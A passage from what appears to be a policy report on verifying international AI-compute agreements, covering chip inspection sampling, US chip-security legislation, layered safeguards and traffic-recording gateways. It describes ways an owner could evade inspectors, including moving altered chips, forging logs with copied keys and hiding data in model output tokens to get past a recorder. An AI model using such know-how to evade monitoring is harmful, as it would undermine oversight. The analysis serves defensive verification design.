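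Instead of attacking governed chips, a state could get computing power in other ways, such as smuggling in unregistered chips or making its own. Once an attack costs more than the cheapest alternative, making the governed chips even harder to break adds little protection.

### When delay is enough

Even if a state can afford the attack, delay may protect other countries if they can use the time to respond. Suppose a state openly starts unlocking its 100,000 chips, and other countries need 90 days to organise an effective response. With the circuit edit, the state would have treated 4,500 chips by day 90. Those chips would have run for 45 days on average, so, ignoring ruined chips, they would have done as much work as the whole fleet does in about two days. The state would get about 77 days of work from the whole fleet with the board change, and nearly all 90 with the firmware flaw.

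Pay-television companies used delay in this way. When pirate cards appeared on the market, the companies sent a signal that switched legitimate cards to new keys. The pirates' customers lost their service until the pirates repeated the attack.

Time that a state spends on research protects other countries much less than time it has to spend after breaking the agreement, because it can find the attack, buy the machines and train the operators beforehand. Those preparations give other countries extra time only if they notice them, for example by spotting an order for 200 ion-beam machines. Against a covert attacker, any delay is useful only if someone discovers the work while it is going on.

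Delay can also reduce what the attacker gains. Ansari reports that the computing power used to train frontier models has doubled about every six months. If that continued, a state delayed by a year would need four times as much computing power to match the largest new training runs. Better algorithms partly offset this, because they let the state do more with the chips it has unlocked.

### Why published estimates are scarce

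Most published research covers the cost of finding an attack in much more detail than the cost of repeating it. Researchers usually stop after succeeding on a few devices, since further successes would add nothing to their paper. As a result, the time per chip and the success rate, which matter most for a fleet, are the least well known.

Accelerators are also expensive to experiment on. An attacker can ruin hundreds of one-dollar RP2350s while developing an attack, but ruining 30 accelerators would cost $900,000. And researchers can't measure how long it would take to defeat a licence check or an enclosure that no manufacturer has built yet.

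States have reasons to keep their own estimates secret. Certification laboratories rate many attacks on security chips, but ENISA publishes only general outlines and refers readers to the certification bodies for detailed examples.

In January 2024, CNAS proposed a public prize for finding flaws in the security features of existing AI chips. A prize could also measure the cost of repeating an attack. Entrants might have to unlock 20 chips in a row, keep them running at full power for a month, and report their hours and equipment. The chips would cost about $600,000. If all 20 were unlocked and lasted the month, the organisers could be 95 percent confident that the method's success rate was above 86 percent.

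## How many chips must inspectors examine to catch tampering?

An owner who alters 1,000 chips in a fleet of 100,000 can hide them among the unaltered ones. Inspectors can't take every chip apart, so they have to decide how large a random sample to examine.

### The chance of catching at least one

Suppose the owner has altered a share f of the chips, and examining an altered chip reveals the tampering with probability q. Examining one randomly chosen chip then exposes the cheat with probability qf and finds nothing with probability 1 − qf. If inspectors examine n chips, the chance that they find nothing every time is about (1 − qf)ⁿ. Their chance of catching at least one altered chip is therefore about

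1 − (1 − qf)ⁿ.

If 1 percent of chips have been altered and an examination always detects tampering, examining 300 chips gives inspectors a 95 percent chance of catching at least one altered chip. If an examination detects tampering only 30 percent of the time, that chance falls to 59 percent, and inspectors need about 1,000 examinations to reach 95 percent. In general, a 95 percent chance requires roughly 3/(qf) examinations, where q is the probability that examining an altered chip reveals the tampering and f is the fraction of chips altered.

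The formula doesn't include the size of the fleet, so 300 perfect examinations work as well on 10 million chips as on 100,000 if the owner has altered the same share. But an owner who cheats usually needs a certain number of altered chips, whatever the size of the fleet. In a fleet of 10 million, 1,000 altered chips are only 0.01 percent, and inspectors would need about 30,000 perfect examinations.

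Aarne and Petrie start with a sampling rate for newly made chips and calculate the chance of catching tampering. If inspectors sample one chip in 1,000, each of 1,000 altered chips has a 0.1 percent chance of entering the sample. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.999^1,000, or 63 percent. (Their footnote mistakenly gives this as the chance that none does.) Sampling three chips in 1,000 would raise it to 95 percent. If inspectors sampled one in 1,000 but imaged only a tenth of those, and only imaging could reveal the change, their chance of detecting an altered chip would fall below 10 percent.

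### How nuclear inspectors choose a sample

The IAEA uses nearly the same formula, solved for the sample size. If a store holds N items, a state would have to falsify r of them to get what it wants, and the agency accepts a chance β of missing them all, it examines about

n = N(1 − β^(1/r)).

For plutonium, the agency bases r on 8 kilograms, roughly enough for a bomb. Suppose a store holds 1,000 containers with 2 kilograms in each. If a state emptied four of them, inspectors would have to check about 440 containers for a 90 percent chance of finding an empty one. If it instead took a tenth of the plutonium from 40 containers, inspectors would need to check only about 56 for the same chance of finding one, but with an instrument precise enough to detect that a tenth is missing. The IAEA plans for both, using quick, rough measurements on many items and slow, precise ones on a few.

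Instead of freeing 1 percent of the chips, a chip owner could hide the same amount of work by making every chip's meter under-report by 1 percent. Almost any sample would then include altered chips, but inspectors would need a very accurate test of the meter.

Choosing r is harder for chips, because no fixed amount of computing corresponds to a bomb. The EU AI Act's threshold of 10^25 operations could serve as an example. An H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second at the precision common in training. At 40 percent of that speed, about 800 chips would finish a training run of that size in a year. To have a 95 percent chance of catching at least one of 800 altered chips among 100,000, inspectors would need about 370 perfect examinations. Fine-tuning might take 1 percent as much computing, which eight chips could do in a year. The same chance of catching at least one of those eight would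 require about 31,000 examinations. Sampling can therefore deter large secret training runs with a manageable number of examinations, but it does little against small violations.

### What an examination can reveal

The value of q depends on what the owner did and how the inspectors look.

| Examination | What it could reveal | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Challenge the device key | A substitute without the key | A copied key, or changes that leave the key working |
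| Check the seals and enclosure | Entry since the last visit | A skilful reclosure, or tampering in the factory |
| X-ray the package | Added or missing parts and altered coarse wiring | Changes to individual transistors |
| Compare electrical measurements with a reference | Reworked packaging or large added circuits | Small circuit changes |
| View the back of the die in infrared light | Thinned silicon and large ion-beam cuts | Changes too small for infrared light to resolve |
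| Take the chip apart and image it | Most changes to cells and wires | Dopant trojans, and changes in areas nobody photographs |

None of these examinations reveals that an owner has measured and copied a key without damaging the chip, as Roche did with YubiKeys. They also miss unauthorised firmware that disappeared when the owner restarted the chip. For those attacks q is close to zero, so a larger sample doesn't help.

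Little has been published on inspecting large packages for tampering. Manufacturers routinely X-ray packages to look for bad solder joints, so inspectors could probably find an added component or a rerouted connection between dies. But the whole-chip comparisons at Ruhr University Bochum covered dies of about a square millimetre, and the sharpest X-ray images required cutting a tiny sample out of the chip. Few if any public tests have found a single rewired transistor inside a complete accelerator package without destroying the package.

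Electrical comparison might be better at detecting tampering by a chip's owner than tampering at the factory. Inspectors looking for a factory trojan have to compare the chip with a different chip that they trust, and normal manufacturing variation hides small changes. They can check for later tampering by comparing a chip with measurements of the same chip from the day it was registered. The remaining difficulty is ageing, which changed the sensor readings considerably in Cetin and colleagues' experiment.

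Many quick checks can be more likely to catch tampering than a few thorough ones. Suppose inspectors have 100 eight-hour working days and the owner has altered 1 percent of the fleet. If a check takes ten minutes and detects an altered chip 5 percent of the time, inspectors can do 4,800 checks and have a 91 percent chance of catching the owner. If a check takes a full day and detects an altered chip 95 percent of the time, they can do only 100 checks and have a 62 percent chance.

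That comparison assumes that each examination has an independent chance of detecting tampering, which may be false. A q of 0.3 could mean that detection depends on luck, for instance because inspectors X-ray a random third of each package. Or it could mean that inspectors think there is a 30 percent chance that their test can detect this kind of tampering at all. In the first case, 1,000 examinations give a 95 percent chance of catching an owner who has altered 1 percent of the chips. In the second, the chance never exceeds 30 percent, however many chips inspectors examine. The second case is more realistic for a state, because an owner who can buy the same instruments will practise until altered chips pass. Adding a different test then helps more than examining more chips. If two tests each had a 30 percent chance of working, and they failed for unrelated reasons, the maximum chance of detection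 would rise to 51 percent.

The main reason to destroy a few chips even when quicker tests exist is that an owner can often restore a chip's outward appearance, but a cut wire inside it stays cut. Taking apart 300 chips, or 0.3 percent of a fleet of 100,000, would cost $9 million at $30,000 each. Time is a bigger constraint. At the imaging speed of the Bochum researchers, photographing one small security block with the finer pixels that a modern chip requires would take almost three days. Ten microscopes would need about 12 weeks to photograph just that block on all 300 chips, plus the time to prepare them.

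### Moving chips and showing substitutes

The formula works only if every altered chip is as likely to be examined as any other. An owner who knows the date of a visit can move the altered chips out beforehand. At four chips to a tray, 1,000 chips fill 250 trays. Ten pairs of technicians, with each pair taking ten minutes per tray, could remove them all in about four hours.

Inspectors therefore need to arrive at short notice. Under the IAEA's Additional Protocol, which gives nuclear inspectors wider access, inspectors usually give 24 hours' notice, or two hours for a building on a site they are already visiting. Twenty-four hours would be far too long for chip inspections unless cameras or seals covered the exits.

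A registry also helps if inspectors pick serial numbers from it and ask the owner to produce those chips, instead of picking chips from the racks. A missing chip counts against the owner, and inspectors don't need a laboratory to notice it, so moving altered chips away would make the owner easier to catch. Inspectors can test for decoys by making each chosen device sign a fresh challenge and complete a large calculation at full speed.

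Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals for international agreements and found that seven include a registry of chip locations. Six include challenge inspections, which let inspectors demand access to a place they suspect. Inspectors who pick chips from a registry cannot pick an unregistered one, and the first registry would probably have large gaps. *How to Catch a GPU* cites work by Epoch AI that traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, though some of the remaining 4.5 million belong to smaller known companies.

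### Altering chips after the visit

An examination shows only that a chip was sound on the day it was examined. If inspectors never examine the same chip twice, the owner can safely alter the ones that have already passed. Every chip should therefore stay eligible for examination, however recently it last passed.

Spreading the examinations over the year also shortens the time that tampering goes undetected. If 1 percent of chips are altered and the test is perfect, examining 25 chips a month gives a 22 percent chance of finding an altered chip each month and a 95 percent chance over a year. On average, tampering is caught after about four months. Examining 300 chips in a single annual visit gives the same 95 percent chance, but an owner who starts tampering just after the visit has almost a year before the next one.

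Aarne and Petrie propose that chips log when they are switched on and off, and that owners explain the gaps at the next inspection. Sending a chip to a laboratory for a day would leave a day-long gap. Inspectors could examine chips with unexplained gaps first, which would raise f among the chips they examine.

An attack on the memory bus takes minutes and would look like an ordinary restart in these logs, and an owner could explain a longer gap as a repair. An owner who has taken control of a chip might also rewrite its log. To prevent that, the chip should regularly send signed copies to the inspectors, who would then notice missing reports while it was off. But an owner with a copy of the device key could forge those reports.

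### How many missing chips to accept

An owner can also keep an altered chip out of the sample by reporting it lost or broken. If 5 percent of a fleet of 100,000 failed each year, an owner who reported 6 percent could hide 1,000 chips a year. The failure rate depends on heat and workload, so inspectors wouldn't know it well enough to challenge the claim, even though chance alone would move the total by only about 70 chips in a typical year.

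With verified disposal, the owner has to hand over every failed chip to be identified and destroyed. The only chips left unaccounted for are those the owner can't produce, for example because they were stolen. An agreement can limit how many chips can be missing and treat any excess as a violation, whatever the explanation.

If inspectors accept 50 missing chips a year, the owner can hide at most 200 this way in four years. At the H100 speeds used above, those 200 chips would need about four more years to finish a training run of 10^25 operations. They could finish a fine-tuning job that needs 1 percent as much computing in about two weeks.

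The limit should be a fixed number of chips, because a percentage lets larger owners hide more. A limit of 0.05 percent is 50 chips in a fleet of 100,000 but 5,000 in a fleet of 10 million. Nuclear inspectors have the same problem at large plants. If a plant processes 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year, a measurement error of 0.1 percent is 8 kilograms, enough for a bomb. Inspectors could set the limit for chips close to zero, because chips can be counted exactly, whereas plutonium sticks to pipes and has to be measured.

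### What US law would require

The Chip Security Act would introduce much weaker inspections. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version on 26 March 2026. In June, Representative Huizenga offered a revised text for the annual defence bill (*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026). It would give the Commerce Department a year to require that exported AI chips have a "chip security mechanism" that can reliably show whether someone has illegally diverted them. Periodic on-site audits or inventories would qualify, but so would periodic statements from a reliable company that all the chips are accounted for, or location checks based on signal timing.

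The law is meant to find smuggled chips, not altered ones. An auditor who counted the chips and matched their serial numbers could satisfy it without examining any of them for tampering. It doesn't direct the department to require a kill switch or any location check that needs hardware changes, and it exempts chips in the United States. The department may keep a record of each exported chip's location and user but doesn't have to.

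The March version required a rule that owners or sellers report failed checks, including evidence of tampering, but in Huizenga's version the rule "may include" that duty. His text does require the department to study tamper protection within two years and estimate the cost of defeating it at scale. Published research mostly lacks such estimates.

Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that "periodic" audits need not be random or at short notice, so an owner could move incriminating chips before an audit. Rehman has no legal training, but the objection follows from the sampling formula. Rehman also notes that the original bill of May 2025 allowed 180 days for the first requirements, and that stronger mechanisms might now take about four years.

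The government doesn't seem to expect to carry out many inspections itself. The Congressional Budget Office's cost estimate for the March version of the bill, *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), assumes ten more employees and $12 million in spending through 2031. The tasks it lists are writing rules, processing licences, identifying unlicensed exporters and preparing reports, but not visiting data centres. By comparison, supervising repairs at one site with 100,000 chips could occupy six inspectors.

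*Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, concludes that signal-timing checks, with inspections to investigate leads, would be the most robust and feasible way to verify where chips are. It judges these checks more cost-effective than inspections and easier to extend to more chips. But it stresses that they have significant shortcomings, and it leaves the decision to use them to policymakers. Good leads would let inspectors examine far fewer chips. If one in five flagged chips were altered or missing, checking 14 would give a 95 percent chance of finding at least one, provided the inspectors never missed a problem. But an owner who can forge location reports produces no leads, so inspectors should still choose some chips at random.

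The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents US chipmakers including Nvidia, opposed the bill in March and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, told MIT Technology Review in November that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could do the tracking (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to requests for comment.

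Nvidia has since moved partway towards Foster's position. On 30 November it announced that specialist GPU cloud companies outside the United States must use its Fleet Intelligence monitoring software (Martin 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). Neither this announcement nor Foster's account shows that the tracking would withstand a state attacker, because a location check that works well on honest owners' chips can still fail once someone copies a key.

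The Chip Security Act is now close to becoming law. Chow (2026) reports in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* that lawmakers moved in July to add three export-control measures aimed at China to the defence bill. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed on 3 December to include them. Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that his was the last approval needed and that the Chip Security Act was one of the three measures. Congress had not released the final text as of 4 December, so the wording on audits and tampering could still change.

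Another of the three measures would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. Inspectors would therefore audit the newest chips mostly in other countries, where the main suspects are smugglers and their customers rather than the host government. Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate an advanced GPU, with the licence verified before the chip could connect.

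## Can safeguards outside the chip make up for chips that can be broken?

Seals, cameras, inspections and records of network traffic can all expose an owner whose chips no longer report accurately. None is reliable alone, but an owner who cheats has to get past all of them. Security engineers call this defence in depth. How much it helps depends on whether the safeguards fail for different reasons.

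### When the probabilities multiply

Suppose a data centre has three safeguards: signed reports from the chips, seals watched by cameras, and a record of network traffic. Each misses a certain kind of cheating 20 percent of the time. If they fail independently, the chance that all three miss it is 0.2³, or 0.8 percent.

Now suppose one inspector is responsible for all three safeguards, and there is a 10 percent chance that the owner has bribed the inspector to make them all useless. The chance of missing the cheat rises from 0.8 percent to 10.7 percent (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.008), about 13 times as high. Adding a fourth safeguard would lower it only to 10.1 percent if the same inspector ran it, but to 2.1 percent if someone else did.

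Testing the safeguards one at a time would hide this problem. Each would miss cheating 28 percent of the time, counting the bribe. Multiplying the three rates gives a 2.2 percent chance that all three miss it, which is about a fifth of the true risk.

Stolen keys can defeat several safeguards at once, as a bribed inspector can. If one supplier loads the signing keys into the chips, the cameras and the seal readers, a thief who copies the supplier's list can forge evidence from all of them. Before adding another safeguard, a designer should check whether any single theft, bribe or power cut would defeat several existing ones.

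The same concern applies to the computers that check the evidence. In a 2026 working paper, *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya proposes that the owner, the verifier and a third party each supply a computer, and that the system release a verdict only if all three agree. Agreement is weak evidence if the computers share a vulnerability, so Cankaya wants their parts to come from separate suppliers and their software to have little code in common.

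### Deterring an owner who must stay hidden

Inspectors need to catch a covert attacker only once. Cankaya borrows a rule from cryptography that cheating isn't worthwhile if the chance of being caught, multiplied by the loss from being caught, exceeds the expected gain. If a state would lose three times as much from exposure as it hoped to gain by cheating, any chance of detection above one in three is enough to deter it. But if the state expects to gain more than it would lose from exposure, even certain detection won't deter it.

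Cankaya points out that a state could also practise on a replica of the whole monitoring system, then use only the attacks that worked reliably. The human parts of the system, such as an inspector's decision to visit on a particular night, would be harder to copy.

Adding safeguards also produces more false alarms, just as adding sensors to an enclosure does. Cankaya notes that a mismatch in the records doesn't show whether the cause was cheating, a faulty memory bit or a software error. If inspectors excuse every mismatch as a malfunction, cheats can pass off violations as malfunctions, but if inspectors treat every mismatch as a violation, the agreement will soon collapse. Cankaya wants the two sides to study typical faults in advance and agree on steps for investigating them, but doesn't specify the procedure.

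### Harden the chip, inspect it or watch the cables

Researchers disagree about which safeguard should carry most of the weight.

CNAS proposed in January 2024 that chipmakers first add licences through firmware, then make chips tamper-evident, and eventually harden them enough to make physical inspections less necessary. It suggested that the US government tie export permission to each product's security features, and rely on those features in riskier countries only after extensive testing. This approach would require the least work from inspectors in the long run, but it depends on protection that nobody has publicly shown can withstand attacks by a state laboratory.

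Ansari accepts that a state can break its own chips and wants inspectors to be able to find out. He would start with national rules, then add agreements between pairs of countries, and finally treaty inspections. He expects the technology for treaty inspections to take at least six to eight years. His approach is weaker against copied keys and temporary firmware, which may leave no physical marks. Ansari also acknowledges that border detectors can find nuclear material by its radiation, while AI chips give off no such signal.

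Cankaya and colleagues would avoid relying on the chips by recording all the data that enters or leaves a cluster, using equipment that each side can check.

| | Harden the chip | Inspect for tampering | Record the traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| What must withstand the owner | The chip and its enclosure | Seals, cameras and the inspection process | The recorder and the barriers around the cluster |
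| Use with existing chips | Only in weak early versions | Yes | Yes |
| Access for inspectors | Occasional | Regular, including to the chips | Continuous monitoring of the building |
| If the owner expels the inspectors | The chips may still limit or disable themselves | Nothing limits the chips | Nothing limits the chips |

Part of the disagreement is about whether rival states could ever trust the same chip. Cankaya thinks researchers should mostly stop trying to build one, because nuclear arms-control researchers have tried for three decades and succeeded only with extremely simple circuits. In *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026) also found that no single technique protects chip manufacturing well enough, but they recommend combining several. Their approach requires access to factories and then new chips, whereas Cankaya wants something states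 could install on existing hardware within weeks or months.

### Recording traffic at the edge of a cluster

In the design by Cankaya and colleagues, every data cable between the cluster and the outside world passes through a gateway. The process has four steps:

1. The gateway removes places to hide a message. It overwrites adjustable fields in each data packet with random numbers that both sides help to generate, and it releases packets on a fixed schedule so that their timing carries no information.
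2. It computes a hash, a short digital fingerprint, of the packets' contents. The verifier receives only the hashes, and the owner stores the full data.
3. Later, the verifier picks some hashes at random, and the owner has to produce the matching data inside a secure facility.
4. Computers in that facility repeat the declared work, check that it gives the recorded output, and check whether the work was allowed.

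The hashes come from the verifier's equipment, so the owner needs to know that this equipment isn't leaking secrets. A passive optical splitter lets the owner check by sending part of the light in a fibre down a second path. The owner can then see everything the verifier's equipment sends and recompute the hashes. The simplest splitter is two glass fibres fused together. It has no circuit in which to hide a trojan, and an inspector can check it under a microscope. The verifier uses another splitter to check that the owner's equipment hasn't altered the hashes on the way out.

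The gateway measures communication, not computation, so an owner who has stolen every device key and replaced the firmware on every chip would still have to explain the traffic. This approach therefore depends less on the chips being secure than the other two do. It doesn't stop a secret training run, but it makes the resulting model hard to get out of the building.

### What the recorder cannot see

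The owner could hide data in the answers that an AI model sends to customers. Models usually choose among several plausible next words, and small rounding differences between computers make it hard to repeat those choices exactly. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that an owner could hide about 0.1 bits in each token (a word or part of a word) even when the outputs are checked. A cluster of 200,000 GPUs, each producing 2,000 tokens a second, could leak 40 megabits a second, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in less than three days. This worst case assumes that every GPU is fully busy and the owner controls all the outputs. Making the calculations exactly repeatable could prevent most of this leakage.

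Faked hardware failures leak much less data. The owner of the same cluster could send about 1,000 bits a day, or roughly 125 characters of plain text, by choosing when responses break off. That is far too little to move a model but could be enough for the answer to one important question.

The recorder also misses secret work whose results stay inside the cluster. Cankaya and colleagues suggest placing additional recorders on the cables between chips to help with this. Nor can the recorder detect undeclared clusters. Finding those requires a chip registry and intelligence work.

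The gateway also has to be the only way for data to leave. Someone could carry out a disk, or the owner could send signals by radio or through the power lines. Cankaya therefore proposes monitoring who enters, which devices they touch, the cables to the recorders, the outer perimeter, and any suspicious radio signals or sounds. Inspectors would occasionally examine the optical parts and sensors. They wouldn't need to look for altered transistors in the accelerators, but they would still depend on seals, cameras and guards in a building that the host controls.

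No one has yet tested the complete system in hardware. Cankaya and colleagues' software simulation handled about 39 megabits a second, while a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100,000. Other researchers have built filters that run at full speed, so speed is probably not the main obstacle. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, the hardware engineering firm Amodo describes its pilot, which combines network recorders with repeated calculations on a rack of Nvidia H200s.

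### Extending attestation to the whole data centre

Another approach is to keep using the chips' reports but rely on the building to protect the chips. In a May 2025 talk, *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, Onni Aarne proposed linking the attestations of processors, GPUs and network chips with evidence from the building's cameras and access controls. An operator could then prove, for example, that a model had a certain architecture without revealing its weights. Aarne noted that many of the parts exist, but that governments need precise standards before they can require them or reach agreements about them.

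TEE.fail, published five months later, is a good test of the idea. To carry out the attack in Aarne's data centre, someone would first have to open a server without being exposed by the cameras or access records. These safeguards would make up for the chip's weakness only if the cameras didn't use the same kind of vulnerable processor to sign their pictures.

Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* is the most detailed plan for testing such a combination. The company plans to install its equipment on two servers, each with eight H100s, at a government-funded research institute that runs real workloads. The system is meant to verify where the chips are, how the owner uses them and which model they have loaded. A separate board will start before the main processor, check the firmware and sign power readings. Another device will compare the power, network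 and attestation data with a signed list of declared jobs.

The institute will write the test plan without showing it to Lucid in advance, then run the attacks itself. The results will be public whether or not the system holds up. The planned attacks include swapping firmware, forging attestations, falsifying power readings and physical tampering. The attackers' independence from the builder matters for the same reason that safeguards' independence from each other does. A company testing its own product may repeat its design assumptions.

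One of Lucid's targets is to estimate computing work from power use with an error of at most 10 percent. If an owner could exploit the full error in a fleet of 100,000 chips, it could hide the work of 10,000 chips. Power readings would therefore be a useful cross-check on a forged report, but a poor way to find small violations.

Lucid Computing expects the project to take 18 months and had apparently published no results by early December 2026. It says that the system won't be good enough for a treaty and that scaling from two servers to 100,000 accelerators is unsolved. A successful test would still be useful, because public attacks on complete monitoring systems are rare.

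### When the owner stops hiding

A state that no longer minds being caught can expel the inspectors, disconnect the recorders and keep the chips. North Korea expelled nuclear inspectors in December 2002 and tested a nuclear weapon less than four years later.

Breakout time is the arms-control term for the period between an open breach and the forbidden result. It can be very short for AI, because the chips already work. The table shows estimates for 100,000 H100s running at 40 percent of peak speed. The last two columns show breakout times if the state must first unlock the chips, at 4,000 or 50 a day, the rates used earlier to estimate the cost of defeating a fleet. These two columns don't account for ruined chips, and they treat each chip as starting work as soon as it is unlocked.

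| Operations in the training run | No limit on the chips | Board change needed | Circuit edit needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 7 hours | 4 days | 34 days |
| 10^25 | 3 days | 12 days | 3.5 months |
| 10^26 | 29 days | 41 days | 11 months |

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose banning training runs above 10^24 operations. Without a limit built into the chips, a state with this fleet could pass that threshold before other governments had time to agree on a response. If removing the limit required a circuit edit, they would have about a month.

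Licences delay an attacker only after they expire. A state that had just received 30-day licences could complete a run of 10^26 operations before they expired, unless the chips also checked what they were running. Daily licences would cut this to about 3.5 × 10^24 operations, but a short communications failure could then shut down an honest owner's chips.

Scher and colleagues would start with inspectors who have continuous access to the chips, and develop tamper-resistant functions for the chips to reduce the need for inspections later. They would also ban groups of more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent, outside monitored sites. Sixteen H100s could do about 2 × 10^23 operations in a year, a fifth of the training limit. Starting with inspectors makes sense if an agreement has to begin before better chips exist, but it leaves the early years vulnerable to a state that openly breaks the agreement.

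### Doubt and powering down

An agreement can fail even if nobody cheats. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) argued in August that states might consider subversion of the monitoring likely enough to undermine mutual verification. If each of two rivals thinks the other could be cheating undetected, each has a reason to prepare a secret programme, and signs of those preparations would confirm the other's fears. Neither can easily reassure the other, because a state can't prove that its laboratories haven't found a new attack.

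Barnett's last resort is for states to switch off or disconnect their chips while rival inspectors watch. A chip without power can't compute, even if its firmware or wiring has been covertly altered. But this also ends all permitted uses. At $30,000 a chip and a four-year useful life, leaving 100,000 chips idle would waste about $2 million a day, not counting the lost services.

Powering down the chips does little against an open breach, since the host can expel the inspectors and switch the chips back on. Inspectors could store essential parts such as power supplies in another country, but a state with an electronics industry could probably replace them within weeks. Barnett therefore thinks an agreement also needs a credible threat of consequences, including military force in extreme cases. In Barnett's view, leaders worried enough to restrain their own AI development would probably be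 willing to enforce the rules. Their willingness seems less certain when the violator has nuclear weapons.

States that deeply distrust each other have sometimes accepted intrusive checks. Barnett cites the START treaties, under which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to monitoring of their nuclear sites. Barnett also thinks states could recover from losing trustworthy chip monitoring by switching to more costly checks, whereas they could not reverse the spread of better algorithms. An agreement could specify in advance that a newly published attack leads to extra inspections or a temporary shutdown of the affected chips, so that states don't end up disputing whether the agreement still holds.
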